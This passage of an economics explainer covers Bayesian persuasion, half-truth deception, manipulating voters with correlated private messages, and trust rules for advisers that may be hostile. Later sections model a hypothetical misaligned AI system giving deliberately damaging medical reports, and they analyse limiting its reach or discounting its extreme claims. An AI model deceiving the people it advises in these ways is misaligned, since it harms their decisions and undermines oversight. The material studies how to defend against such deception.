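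Misplaced distrust can be just as harmful. If the dealer is honest but the buyer is convinced that he inverts his reports, she buys the cars he warns her about and again earns −0.7. A buyer who can't tell which of several reporting policies the dealer follows needs a response that does reasonably well against all of them. This is a different problem from updating on a report when the policy is known.

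### Half-truths

A dealer can cause the same loss of 0.4 without making a false statement. Suppose a car has 100 parts, each independently sound with probability 0.988, and is good only if all 100 are sound, so about 30% of cars are good. The dealer has a full inspection report but deletes the lines about defective parts before giving it to the buyer. For a car with two defects, the buyer reads 98 true entries, all marked "sound". She assumes that nobody inspected the other two parts, puts the chance that both are sound at 0.988² ≈ 0.98, and buys. She would refuse only if at least 58 lines were missing, so in practice she buys every car.

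She is again mistaken about the policy, because she thinks the gaps in the report are unrelated to what the missing lines would have shown. A buyer who knew that the dealer deletes only defects would read any gap as a defect and earn 0.3.

*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies this kind of deception in general. Its model has two stages of yes-or-no variables. The first-stage variables are independent, and each second-stage variable depends on some of them. An adversary sees all the first-stage values and hides up to *k* of them. The observer sees the rest and predicts the second stage by correct Bayesian updating, unaware that anyone chose what she sees. The adversary wants either to make her prediction as wrong as possible or to move it towards a target.

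The paper's first theorem is that, for a wide class of distance measures, hiding variables is enough in some networks to push the average gap between the observer's prediction and the correct one close to the largest that the measure allows. The construction resembles the inspection report. Each of *n* first-stage variables is "defective" with probability log(*n*)/*n*, and a single defect changes everything in the second stage. With 1,000 parts, each has about a 0.7% chance of being defective, so a typical car has seven defects and only one car in 1,000 has none. After the adversary hides the seven, the observer is 95% sure that the car is sound. In the proof, the adversary can hide as many variables as it likes, or at least a fixed fraction of them.

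Estornell and colleagues argue that even careful Bayesians often overlook adversaries. For example, trading algorithms learned to exploit data on pending orders, and other traders then fooled them with fake orders. When the paper appeared, the standard open-source software for self-driving cars had almost no defences against manipulated inputs.

Estornell and colleagues also prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm for choosing which variables to hide can guarantee even a polynomial fraction of the greatest possible distortion unless P = NP, which almost all computer scientists doubt. The proof shows that the adversary's task can require solving the satisfiability problem, which is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Every first-stage variable is 1, but the observer thinks each one is almost certainly 0 unless she sees it. Hiding a variable therefore sets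 it to 0 in her mind, so choosing what to hide amounts to choosing values for the formula's variables. The adversary can convince her that the formula is true only by finding values that satisfy it. The problem is no easier if the algorithm can use randomness or the adversary has a target belief.

More orderly networks are easier to attack:

| How the second stage depends on the first | What an efficient attacker can do |
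|---|---|
| In any way at all | Cannot guarantee even a polynomial fraction of the best distortion |
| Only through the number of 1s among the inputs | Cannot get arbitrarily close to the best, but can guarantee 1/*n* of it if the effect always runs in one direction |
| Through a weighted sum of the inputs | Can find the best set exactly |

In the last case, each hidden variable adds a fixed amount to the distortion whatever else is hidden, so the attacker ranks the variables and hides the top *k*. For the other cases, the paper also tries a greedy method, which at each step hides whichever variable adds most to the distortion. This method can do arbitrarily badly on networks designed to defeat it, but on randomly generated networks it clearly outperformed the method that has a guarantee.

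The hardness results should give an observer little reassurance, because they concern the best possible attack on a worst-case network. The dealer in the example can see without an algorithm that he should delete the defects. The observer's protection comes from knowing who decided which lines to leave blank.

### Private messages to a group

Now suppose three friends will own the car jointly and decide by majority vote whether to buy it. Each has the same payoffs as the single buyer, knows the dealer's policy and updates correctly. Each votes "sincerely", which in this literature means as if the decision were hers alone.

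If the dealer must speak to all three friends at once, they behave like a single buyer, and his best policy is the same as with one buyer. He recommends every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, which sells 60% of his cars and leaves the friends with an expected payoff of 0.

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) examines what changes when the sender can speak to each voter privately. Its example uses the same numbers, but the sender is a government that wants a committee to ban cars on certain days. Private messages don't help the sender if it draws them independently. If each friend separately hears "buy" for 3/7 of the bad cars, two or more friends hear it for only 39% of the bad cars, and sales fall to 58%.

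The dealer does better by coordinating his messages. If the car is good, he tells all three friends to buy. If it is bad, then with probability 9/14 he tells two of them, chosen at random, to buy and the third not to. With probability 5/14 he tells all three not to buy. Each friend then hears "buy" about a bad car with probability 2/3 × 9/14 = 3/7, as before. Her posterior that the car is good is one half, and she votes to buy. But a bad car now gets the two votes it needs with probability 9/14, so the friends buy 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75% of the cars. They earn 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 each, compared with 0 if they had never spoken to the dealer.

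The dealer sells more cars in private because he needs fewer "buy" messages to sell each bad one. Out of 1,000 cars, 300 are good, and he sends three "buy" messages about each, or 900 in total. He can then send 900 "buy" messages about bad cars while keeping every friend's posterior at one half. In public he has to use three messages per bad car and sells 300 of them, while in private he uses only the two he needs and sells 450.

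Each friend would be safe if her vote alone decided whether to buy, since she would then break even on the cars the dealer told her to buy. The theorem doesn't apply here because her payoff also depends on the other two friends' votes. Even when the dealer truthfully tells her that a car is bad, she has to pay for it if the other two vote to buy it.

How many votes a purchase requires therefore matters a great deal. Kerman and colleagues prove that with *n* sincere voters, of whom *k* must agree, the sender can win with probability (*n* + *k*)/*k* times the prior, up to a maximum of 1. For the three friends that gives:

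| Votes needed to buy | Cars bought per 1,000 | Bad cars among them | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 700 | −0.40 |
| Two | 750 | 450 | −0.15 |
| Three | 600 | 300 | 0 |

Unanimity removes the advantage of private messages altogether, because the dealer then needs all three votes for every car.

The friends could also compare what the dealer told them. All three hear "buy" only when the car is good, so anyone who saw all the messages would know whether it was. Pooling the messages would raise the average payoff from −0.15 to 0.3. A dealer who expected them to compare would go back to a public message, which would leave them with a payoff of 0.

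### Voters who ask when their vote matters

A friend who considers when her vote matters will not follow this advice. Her vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome, only when the other two disagree. Suppose she hears "buy". If the car is good, the other two have also heard "buy", and their votes settle the outcome. If it is bad, only one of them has, and her vote decides. Her vote therefore matters only when the car is bad, so she should vote against buying it, even though her posterior is one half. Political scientists call this the swing voter's curse. If all three friends reason this way, the 75% scheme fails.

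Kerman and colleagues go on to ask what the sender can achieve if sincere voting has to be an equilibrium. Unless the rule is unanimity, the best scheme makes sure that nobody is ever pivotal. When the state is bad, the sender persuades *k* + 1 voters instead of *k*, so that any one of them could change her vote without effect. The probability of winning becomes (*n* + *k* + 1)/(*k* + 1) times the prior. For three friends this means persuading all three, and sales return to 60%. In larger groups one spare vote costs the sender very little. With a prior of 0.3 and a simple majority, the two formulas give the following purchase rates:

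| Number of voters | Public message | Private, sincere voters | Private, sincere voting must be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 11 | 60% | 85% | 77% |
| 101 | 60% | 89% | 88% |

The average payoff is 0.6 minus the purchase rate, so a group of 101 loses about 0.28 per car. Considering when their votes would be pivotal protects voters in a committee of three but does almost nothing for those in a shareholder meeting. Voters in the larger groups have no reason to depart from sincere voting, though their reason to stick to it is weak because no single vote matters.

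The requirement also rules out a worse equilibrium, in which everyone votes yes whatever the message because no single voter can then change the result. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023) point out in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, the published version of the paper, that this is the sender's favourite equilibrium, but they set it aside as unappealing.

Voters who do think about pivotality can be manipulated by schemes designed for them. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, describe a scheme that mirrors an example by Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Persuasion*. In the case of the three friends, a hostile dealer tells all three the opposite of the truth for 99% of the cars. For the other 1%, he tells the truth to two of them, chosen at random, and lies to the third. A friend who hears "buy" is pivotal only if exactly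 one of the others has heard it too, which happens only when the car is good, so she votes to buy. By the same reasoning, a friend who hears "don't buy" votes against. The group follows advice that is almost always false and earns 0.01 × 0.3 − 0.99 × 0.7 = −0.69, nearly the worst possible result, even though everyone knows the dealer's policy.

Sincere voters would do very well against this dealer, earning 0.29 as a group, because each would notice that "buy" almost always means a bad car and vote the other way. Each way of voting can be exploited by a scheme that fails against the other.

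The friends can still avoid the bad outcome. Heese and Lauermann cite McLennan's (1998) theorem that when all voters want the same thing, the symmetric strategy that is best for them is an equilibrium. Since the friends could always ignore the dealer, at least one equilibrium is at least as good for them as no advice, and here one yields at least 0.29. A group with a common interest loses money only if its members settle on a bad equilibrium or don't vote strategically.

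The scheme for the three friends depends on knowing exactly how many votes a purchase needs. Heese and Lauermann's main result does not. They consider a large majority election between two policies. Voters need different amounts of evidence before they change sides, a minority are committed partisans, and each voter has her own noisy information. If nobody interferes, the majority almost certainly chooses the policy it would choose if it knew the state. Adding public messages doesn't change this, nor does adding private messages that the sender draws independently for each voter. *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) found that private messages never help a sender facing a strategic committee and may hurt the sender, but the private messages in that model are also independent.

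Correlated private messages can completely overturn the result. To get the wrong policy elected in each state, the sender tells everyone the truth with probability close to 1. In the rare remaining cases, it sends nearly everyone an empty message and a few people a false one. Voters with empty messages rely on their own noisy information and disagree, so these elections are closer than those in which everyone gets a definite message. A voter with a definite message chooses how to vote by supposing that her vote will decide the election. That would require a close election, so she infers that this is one of the rare cases and that her message is false, and she votes against it. Because the messages are nearly always true, the wrong policy nearly always wins.

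The sender can manipulate the vote without knowing the voters' preferences or private information, and with almost no power of commitment. The electorate doesn't have to be huge. In one example, a group of 11 voters chooses the sender's preferred policy with probability 93%. In another, with 199 voters, manipulation succeeds almost every time even though 40% of them vote sincerely.

Real voters probably wouldn't behave like this, since the result depends on their drawing a strong conclusion from a tied election, which hardly ever happens. Heese and Lauermann also prove that the same messages allow another equilibrium in which the right policy wins. They argue that the manipulated equilibrium is more robust, because a voter with a definite message would still vote against that message if the others behaved somewhat differently, or even if they all voted sincerely. The theorem is best read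 as showing that voters' rationality doesn't guarantee the outcome of a vote when correlated private messages can't be ruled out.

### Voters who want different things

When members of a group have different interests, a sender can hurt all of them with a public signal. Alonso and Câmara's *Persuading Voters* studies a politician whose proposal would benefit one voter and harm two others, with the state determining which voter benefits. A 2019 paper of the same title by Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti gives a numerical example. Three states are equally likely, and in each a different voter gets +1 from the challenger while the other two get −1. The incumbent is worth −1/4 to everyone. Without information, all three vote for the incumbent because each expects −1/3 from the challenger. If the voters knew the state, the incumbent would win by two votes to one.

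The sender wins every time by truthfully ruling out one state, chosen at random from the two that are not the actual one. Two voters then each see an even chance of being the one who gains, so they expect 0 from the challenger and vote for the challenger. One of them gains and the other loses. Since the challenger wins in every state, each voter gets −1/3 on average, which is 1/12 less than if the sender had kept quiet. Voters can't avoid this loss by considering whether their votes are decisive, because the two in the majority already know that theirs are. Comparing messages doesn't help either, because everyone has heard the same one.

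Private messages usually give the sender more power than public ones. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven sincere voters in which the sender is certain to win with the best private scheme but can never win with a public one. Castiglioni and colleagues show that private schemes are also easier to design. When voters are sincere, a sender can efficiently compute the best private scheme, but even approximating the best public one is intractable. Their explanation is that public messages make it hard to coordinate voters with different preferences.

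The sender has somewhat less power when voting yes can harm the voter personally. A manager who backs a project that fails, for example, may suffer for it even if her vote made no difference. In Chan and colleagues' model, the sender concentrates on the voters who lose least by voting yes, and they are the most likely to support its favoured action when that action is wrong. Private messages still get the action adopted more often than public ones. But if no voter would choose the action without persuasion, the sender cannot get it adopted every time.

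A group can also suffer when some of its members misplace their trust. Grunewald, Klümper and Kräkel (2024) model an election in which candidates manipulate public information about how much good they would do, and part of the electorate takes that information at face value. The manipulation leads the electorate to choose a worse candidate, which also harms the voters who saw through it. In this model, educating the naive voters can improve the choice of candidate but also drive political attitudes further apart.

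## Deciding how much to trust a sender that may be hostile

The buyer can lose 0.7 per car by wrongly trusting an adviser, and just as much by wrongly distrusting him. Most buyers don't know an adviser's policy well enough to rule out either mistake, but they may have some idea how likely he is to be honest. Dworczak and Smolin work out how a buyer can best use that probability.

### Honest with probability α

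The adviser in their model doesn't have to know the state, but he has a belief about it. With alignment probability α, he reports that belief truthfully. Otherwise, he can use what he knows to choose the most damaging report. The decision maker sees the report but can't tell which kind of adviser sent it. She may also have information that he does not see.

She picks a rule that fixes what she will do after each possible report, and she values the rule at

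V = α × A + (1 − α) × B.

Here A is her expected payoff if the reports are true, and B is the lowest expected payoff that any pattern of reports could leave her with. The best rule is the one with the highest V. To compute V, she needs a probability that the adviser is misaligned, but not probabilities for the many ways he might be misaligned. The formula follows a criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, a weighted average of the best and worst cases.

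### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the adviser knows whether each car is good. If the buyer follows his advice, an honest adviser brings her 0.3 per car. A hostile one talks her out of every good car and into every bad one, which costs her 0.7. Her guaranteed payoff from following him is

0.3α − 0.7(1 − α) = α − 0.7.

Ignoring him brings 0, so she should follow him only if α is above 0.7.

Following the adviser only some of the time doesn't help. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to act on a recommendation, she gets half of α − 0.7, which is worse than always following him when α is above 0.7 and worse than ignoring him when it is below. Doing the opposite of what he recommends also fails, even at α = 0.2, when four advisers in five are hostile. If she bought the cars she was warned about, a hostile adviser would tell the truth, and she would buy all the bad cars.

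The general threshold depends on two quantities. Let G be the average gain from buying exactly the cars that the adviser believes are worth buying, and L the average loss from buying exactly the others. For a decision maker with two options and no information of her own, Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold is

the larger of G and L, divided by G + L.

Above it she should take every report at face value, and below it she should ignore them all.

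| Market and adviser | G | L | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of cars good, adviser certain | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 45% good, adviser certain | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 90% good, adviser certain | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 30% good, adviser has an inspection that passes 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 30% good, adviser certain, one car in 1,000 has failing brakes that cost the buyer 10,000 | 0.30 | 10.70 | 0.97 |

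The threshold is never below one half, and it is lowest when the buyer, without advice, would be indifferent between buying and not buying. In a market where 90% of cars are good, she would buy without advice, so the danger is that a hostile adviser will talk her out of buying good cars. The threshold is higher for an adviser who knows less. In the market where 30% of cars are good, L always exceeds G by 0.40, the average loss from buying without advice. Poorer information reduces both L and G but doesn't change the difference between them, so the threshold rises towards 1.

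A buyer who can rule out hostility can follow advice at a lower level of trust. If she knows that the misaligned advisers only want a sale, she expects them to recommend every car, which makes her lose 0.4 on average instead of 0.7. Following the advice then benefits her on average once α exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. If α is between 0.57 and 0.70, the cautious rule makes her reject advice that would have benefited her on average.

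### Why she does not have to bind herself

At α = 0.75, following the advice guarantees the buyer 0.05 per car, and she will still want to follow it when a recommendation arrives.

Suppose hostile advisers always lie. Out of 1,000 cars, honest advisers recommend 225 good ones and hostile advisers recommend 175 bad ones. A recommended car is good with probability 225/400 ≈ 0.56, so the buyer wants it. Only 75 of the 600 cars that get a warning are good, so she doesn't want a car with a warning. Her best response is therefore to follow the advice. If she follows it, a hostile adviser does the most damage by always lying. Each strategy is a best response to the other, which game theorists call a saddle point when the game is one of pure conflict.

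The saddle point also proves that the rule is optimal. Even if she knew that hostile advisers always lie, she could not earn more than 0.05, so no rule can guarantee more than that against every adviser. Dworczak and Smolin show that a saddle point exists whenever the adviser's possible beliefs and the decision maker's possible private information are finite in number. We can therefore check a proposed rule by looking for a hostile strategy that does the most damage to the rule and to which the rule is a best response.

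### Graded decisions and the trust region

Many decisions are matters of degree. Suppose a trader in a market where half the cars are good must name a probability that each car is good. Her penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for a good car and 0 for a bad one. Her adviser's own probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without advice, she always names 0.5 and her penalty is 0.25. If she knew the adviser was honest, her average penalty would be 0.167.

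At α = 0.75, the trader does worse by believing every report than by ignoring them all. If she believes them, a hostile adviser reports 1 when he thinks a car is probably bad and 0 when he thinks it is probably good, which brings her average penalty to 0.313. Her best rule is to accept reports between 0.36 and 0.64 as they stand, and to treat higher ones as 0.64 and lower ones as 0.36. This limits her average penalty to 0.233, which is lower than if she ignored every report.

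| α | Reports taken at face value | Highest average penalty under this rule | Highest average penalty if she believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | 0.250 | 0.458 or more |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Dworczak and Smolin call the set of reports that she takes at face value the trust region. Its ends follow from a balancing condition. Let *m* be the lower end, so that by symmetry the upper end is 1 − *m*. A hostile adviser pushes her to whichever end is farther from his own belief, which means the lower end if his belief is above one half. The reports at or below *m* therefore come from honest advisers with beliefs between 0 and *m* and from hostile advisers with beliefs above one half. For *m* to be the right belief to act on, it has to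 be the average of all the beliefs behind those reports:

α × ∫ (*m* − *x*) d*x* from 0 to *m* = (1 − α) × ∫ (*x* − *m*) d*x* from ½ to 1.

This simplifies to 4α*m*² + 4(1 − α)*m* − 3(1 − α) = 0, and the solution is

*m* = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α).

The same balance holds at the upper end. At α = 0.75, about 395 of every 1,000 reports are above 0.64. Honest advisers send 270 of them, and their beliefs average 0.82. Hostile advisers send the other 125, and their true beliefs average 0.25. The average belief behind all 395 reports is 0.64.

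So a report of 0.99 should get no more weight than a report of 0.70. If she reacted more strongly to 0.99, hostile advisers would all send it. At the saddle point they spread their false reports over the whole extreme range, sending proportionately more of the more extreme ones, so that each report in that range is worth exactly 0.64. They don't send false moderate reports because those would do less damage, so she can take moderate reports literally. A misaligned adviser who isn't trying to hurt her may well send false moderate reports, but the rule's guarantee still holds against him.

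With more than two states, a report is a list of probabilities and the trust region is a set of such lists. When a report *m* falls outside the region, she acts on the trusted belief *m*′ that would cost her least if the report were true. That cost is the Bregman distance,

D(*m*, *m*′) = U(*m*) − (the expected payoff, calculated with *m*, of the action that is best for *m*′),

where U(*m*) is the highest expected payoff she can get when her belief is *m*. In the trader's case it equals (*m* − *m*′)², so she moves to the nearer end of the interval. The hostile adviser looks for the trusted belief at the greatest Bregman distance from his own.

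Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a trust region, and that the region can always be in one piece. In the yes-or-no case, it contains either every belief or only the prior. Widening the region raises the decision maker's payoff from an honest adviser and lowers her payoff from a hostile one, and the best region balances the two. She may trust two beliefs but have to distrust the one halfway between them, because trusting it would give hostile advisers a new damaging report.

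The paper's own application is medical triage. A doctor combines her examination of a patient with an AI system's reading of a scan, then decides whether to order more tests. If missing a sick patient and testing a healthy one are equally bad, the trust region is the same as the trader's. At α = 0.75, the doctor treats a 99% probability of illness from the system as 64%, and she orders tests only if her own information, taken alone, puts the probability at 36% or more. No reading, however high, is enough by itself to make her order tests. If missing a sick patient is the worse mistake, the region shifts upwards, so she trusts high readings more and low readings less. She leans towards testing anyway once illness seems likely, so an exaggerated high reading changes her decision less.

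Hospitals already use imaging AI mostly as a second reader or to set priorities, which fits this advice. A hospital could also send extreme readings to a second radiologist instead of clipping them. For either approach, Dworczak and Smolin recommend settling the protocol in advance rather than judging trust case by case.

The same pattern can arise when no sender wants to hurt anyone. Dworczak and Smolin point to a model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025) in which two interested parties may tamper with the news, one to push the public's belief as high as possible and the other to push it as low as possible. Citizens in that model also take news within an interval literally and treat anything outside it as if it lay at the nearer end. A decision maker who doesn't know which way a source might be biased therefore has a similar reason to discount its most extreme claims.

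### How little alignment is enough

The trader benefits from advice once α exceeds 0.5, but the buyer in the 30% market benefits only once it exceeds 0.7. If the adviser always lies when hostile, a recommendation raises the buyer's probability that the car is good whenever α exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.6, that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.39. This increase is too small to help someone who buys only at 0.50, but it would help someone deciding how much to offer.

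The minimum useful alignment, which Dworczak and Smolin call minimal viable alignment, is the highest α at which a hostile adviser can still make every report worthless. He does this by jamming, which means sending false reports in proportions that keep the decision maker's belief at the prior whatever she hears. With two states the minimum is one half, because false reports can cancel out true ones only if the adviser is at least as likely to be hostile as honest.

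Jamming is harder when there are more states. Suppose exactly one of a car's ten parts is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and a mechanic can replace only one. Without advice, she picks the faulty part one time in ten. If she replaces whatever part the adviser names, she succeeds with probability α, the chance that the adviser is honest, because the worst a hostile adviser can do is name a sound part. An adviser who is honest only one time in five therefore doubles her success rate.

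The limit of one in ten comes from adding up how often the adviser names each part. The advice is worthless only if the adviser names the gearbox equally often whichever part is at fault. Honest advisers name the gearbox whenever it is faulty, so its share of the reports is at least α in those cases, and must then be at least α in all other cases too. The same holds for each of the ten parts, and the ten shares add up to 1, so jamming is possible only if 10α ≤ 1. Jamming is easier with two possible answers because every lie goes to the single wrong answer and can cancel out a truthful report, whereas with ten the lies have to be spread over nine wrong answers.

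With N states, the minimum useful alignment lies between 1/N and 1/2. It is 1/N if the adviser always knows the state. It can be 1/2 however many states there are. This happens, for example, if the adviser's possible beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around a central belief, because a hostile adviser can then always report the mirror image of his belief.

Extra states don't help if the decision maker has only two options. An adviser who can name any of seven faults can still only tell the buyer to buy or walk away, so she still needs α above 0.7. A doubtful adviser is therefore more useful for choosing among many alternatives than for approving or rejecting one. The mechanic's simple rule depends on all wrong choices being equally harmless. If replacing the airbag could injure her, a hostile adviser would keep naming the airbag, and she would have to discount that answer more than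 the others.

### What she has to know beforehand

The model assumes that the buyer knows α, and an error in her estimate directly affects her payoff. If she believes that α is 0.8, she follows the advice and expects to gain at least 0.1 per car. If α is actually 0.6, she may lose 0.1 per car instead.

A buyer who is unsure of α can use the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, at least for a single decision. This works because V is linear in α for any fixed rule. If she knows only that α lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the best rule for α = 0.6 gives her the highest guaranteed V, since no rule does worse when honesty becomes more likely. Finding a defensible range is harder. She can estimate α for a local dealer from the share of local dealers who have cheated their customers, but a new AI system has no comparable population, so its α is a matter of judgement.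 Experience with the same adviser can narrow the range, unless he is behaving well only until deception benefits him.

The decision maker also has to know how well informed the adviser usually is. The trader's cap of 0.64 assumes that his beliefs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If he always knew whether a car was good, a report of 1 would deserve a weight of 0.75 at the same α, because more of the extreme reports would be honest. The model also assumes that an aligned adviser's belief is correct given what he has seen, so it doesn't account for an honest but overconfident adviser who reports 0.9 for cars of which only 60% are good.

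Two papers on delegation drop the assumption that the decision maker knows the distribution of the state. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), she chooses which actions to allow, possibly at random, to limit her expected loss in the worst possible state. In *Random Cap* (2026), she knows the average state but nothing else about its distribution, and the optimal rule limits the adviser with a randomly drawn cap. Both papers assume that the adviser's bias is known, as with the garage that wants its customer to spend £50 too much, so neither protects against an adviser whose aims are unknown.

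Finally, the adviser must not see the decision maker's information. In this model she would never want to share it, since a hostile adviser could use it to tailor his lies. Dworczak and Smolin also take the adviser's information as fixed, whereas *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) lets the decision maker choose what the adviser may see.

### A self-interested sender with partial credibility

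*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender whose honesty is in doubt and that cares only about what the decision maker does. The sender commissions a report from an institution and publicly announces how the institution will produce it. With probability χ, called credibility, the institution does as announced. Otherwise the sender sees the state and dictates the message. The decision maker can't tell which has happened. The sender has full commitment when χ = 1, and its messages are cheap talk when χ = 0.

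Credibility is a weaker property than alignment, because an aligned adviser tells the truth, while a credible institution only carries out a procedure that the sender designed to suit itself. The buyer gets 0.3 from an adviser who is certainly aligned and 0 from a dealer whose inspector is certainly credible.

Suppose the dealer has his cars inspected but can sometimes pressure the inspector, and whenever he does, the car gets a good report. The buyer trusts a good report only if at most 3/7 of the bad cars get one, so the dealer can pressure the inspector at most 3/7 of the time. At χ = 4/7, his pressure alone gives 3/7 of the bad cars a good report, so he has to commission an inspection that catches every bad car. He then sells 600 cars in 1,000, as he would with full commitment. At higher credibility, he can commission a laxer inspection and still sell 600. Below 4/7, no inspection is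 strict enough to make a good report persuasive, and his sales drop to 0.

Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that it happens at some prior and some level of credibility whenever commitment can benefit the sender. It rarely happens at full credibility, so a slight doubt about a sender's commitment usually lowers the sender's payoff only slightly.

The buyer gets 0 at every level of credibility, but other decision makers can gain when credibility falls. In the paper's main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one. A small investment earns it 3/4 or −1/4. The firm invests a large amount if its probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it is below 1/4, and a small amount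 in between. Counting a large investment as 2 and a small one as 1, the leader's best choice of report leads to these results:

| The bank's credibility | Official report | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong a quarter of the time in each direction | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | Never too optimistic, sometimes too gloomy | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | Always right | 1.33 | 0.33 |
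| Below 2/3 | Nothing useful | 1 | 0.25 |

With full credibility, the leader deliberately keeps bad news vague. It leaves a 1/4 chance that the economy is good, just enough for the firm to make a small investment. At a credibility of 2/3, vague bad news no longer works. The firm knows that the leader may have dictated the good news, so it invests heavily only if the official report is completely accurate. An accurate report must sometimes reveal that the economy is certainly bad, which saves the firm from small investments that would lose money. When credibility χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, the firm's average profit is 1 − χ, so the firm does worse as the bank becomes more independent.

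Lipnowski and colleagues call this effect productive mistrust. They show that, except in knife-edge cases, it occurs at some prior and some pair of credibility levels if a fully credible sender would sometimes do best to blur its bad news. The dealer has no reason to blur his. His warnings are already certain under full commitment, so mistrust can't make him reveal more.

The sender does not benefit from lower credibility. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) confirms this for the whole range of equilibrium payoffs, taking into account the sender's incentives when it chooses the report. When the sender partly shares the decision maker's aims, both can lose from a lack of credibility. Lipnowski and colleagues cite Min's (2021) proof that both parties do better with some chance of commitment than with none in Crawford and Sobel's standard example. That example has the same form as the case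 of the garage and its customer.

An inspector's independence therefore helps the buyer less than one might expect if the dealer still decides what the inspector looks for. Pressing for a stricter procedure is safer, since a full inspection by an inspector who is independent 75% of the time would earn the buyer 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125 per car.

### Handing over the decision

So far the decision maker has kept the final choice. If she delegates it, she can no longer clip extreme reports. A trader who let the adviser set the probabilities would risk the same penalty as if she believed every report, which is 0.313 at α = 0.75, compared with 0.25 if she ignored him. Delegation guarantees her a better result than working alone only if α exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86, although advice is useful from α = 1/2 upwards if she keeps the final choice. For the car buyer, the two thresholds are the same, because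 the best use of a trusted adviser in a yes-or-no decision is to do what he says.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when it is rational to delegate to an agent whose beliefs and values are both uncertain. It compares three features of the agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach (the options open to it).

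An agent must meet a very high standard before a decision maker should delegate every possible decision to it. If the two share the same values, Dorst and colleagues (2021) prove that she should be willing to do so exactly when she has "total trust" in the agent. This means that for any quantity X and any threshold *t*, if she learns that the agent expects X to be at least *t*, she will expect at least *t* as well. In symbols, E[X | the agent expects X ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some structural assumptions, that if their values may differ, she must also come to share the agent's preferences between options once she learns its beliefs and values. A car dealer on commission fails this test because he prefers selling a bad car to selling nothing, and the buyer would not come to share that preference.

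The standard is much lower for a limited class of decisions. Suppose someone thinks rain is as likely as not and may be offered a bet on it at some unknown price. Her forecaster is far too timid, and gives a 60% chance of rain on days when it will certainly rain and 40% on days when it certainly won't. Whatever the price turns out to be, she does at least as well by letting him decide whether to take the bet as by deciding alone, and at some prices she does better. She could do better still by seeing his forecast and deciding herself, because she would often overrule him. If a bet that pays 1 costs 0.90, for example, he declines even on days when he says 60%, while she would know that rain was certain and accept.

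Misalignment can also outweigh better knowledge. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it and get 0. By herself she always opens it and averages 2. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding for her. If he shared her values, she would average 2.33. But half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than its contents, and the other half at 3 less, which reduces her average to 1.92. She should decide for herself, even though Bob knows more and is as likely to be biased toward opening the box as against it.

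An agent's reach, meaning the options open to it, can outweigh both considerations. Herrmann and colleagues describe a case in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice will face one of three boxes while Bob will face one of five, including two that carry no risk of loss. With equal chances of each box, she averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 through Bob, so she would gain from hiring him at any fee below 1.23. If the worst of an agent's options were better for her than the best of her own, she would gain by delegating even to a hostile agent. But greater reach also lets a hostile agent do more harm. A dealer who can only recommend a car can cost the buyer the price of one bad car, while a dealer with access to her bank account can spend all her savings on bad cars.

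## Limiting the sender's influence before it speaks

Before a sender she distrusts speaks, a decision maker can restrict which facts its advice may depend on, or commit to a way of responding that makes honesty in the sender's interest. She can do this in addition to discounting the message once it arrives.

### Giving an AI system less to work with

Fudenberg and Liang study a hospital that knows a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating one of these patients is worth 1, treating anyone else is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0, the same payoffs as the car buyer's. The hospital lets an AI system use one more attribute, which 40% of patients have and 60% lack, but doesn't know how this attribute relates to whether the treatment works. The system reports the share of each group for whom the treatment works, and the hospital treats every group with a reported share of at least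 half.

In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, the system reports this, and the hospital earns 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the system reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. The hospital then treats the 60% who don't need it and loses 0.6 per patient. This false report is consistent with everything the hospital knows, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the share of all patients who need treatment. Checking an AI system's claims against established data therefore rules out some lies but can still miss a very harmful one.

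A hostile system can do less harm when the attribute is rarer. Suppose only 19% of patients have it. The system can still get those 19% treated needlessly. To get the other 81% treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which is more than 40% of all patients, and the hospital would know the report was false. For any attribute that isolates a share *q* of patients, with *q* below 20%, the best case is *q* and the worst case is −*q*.

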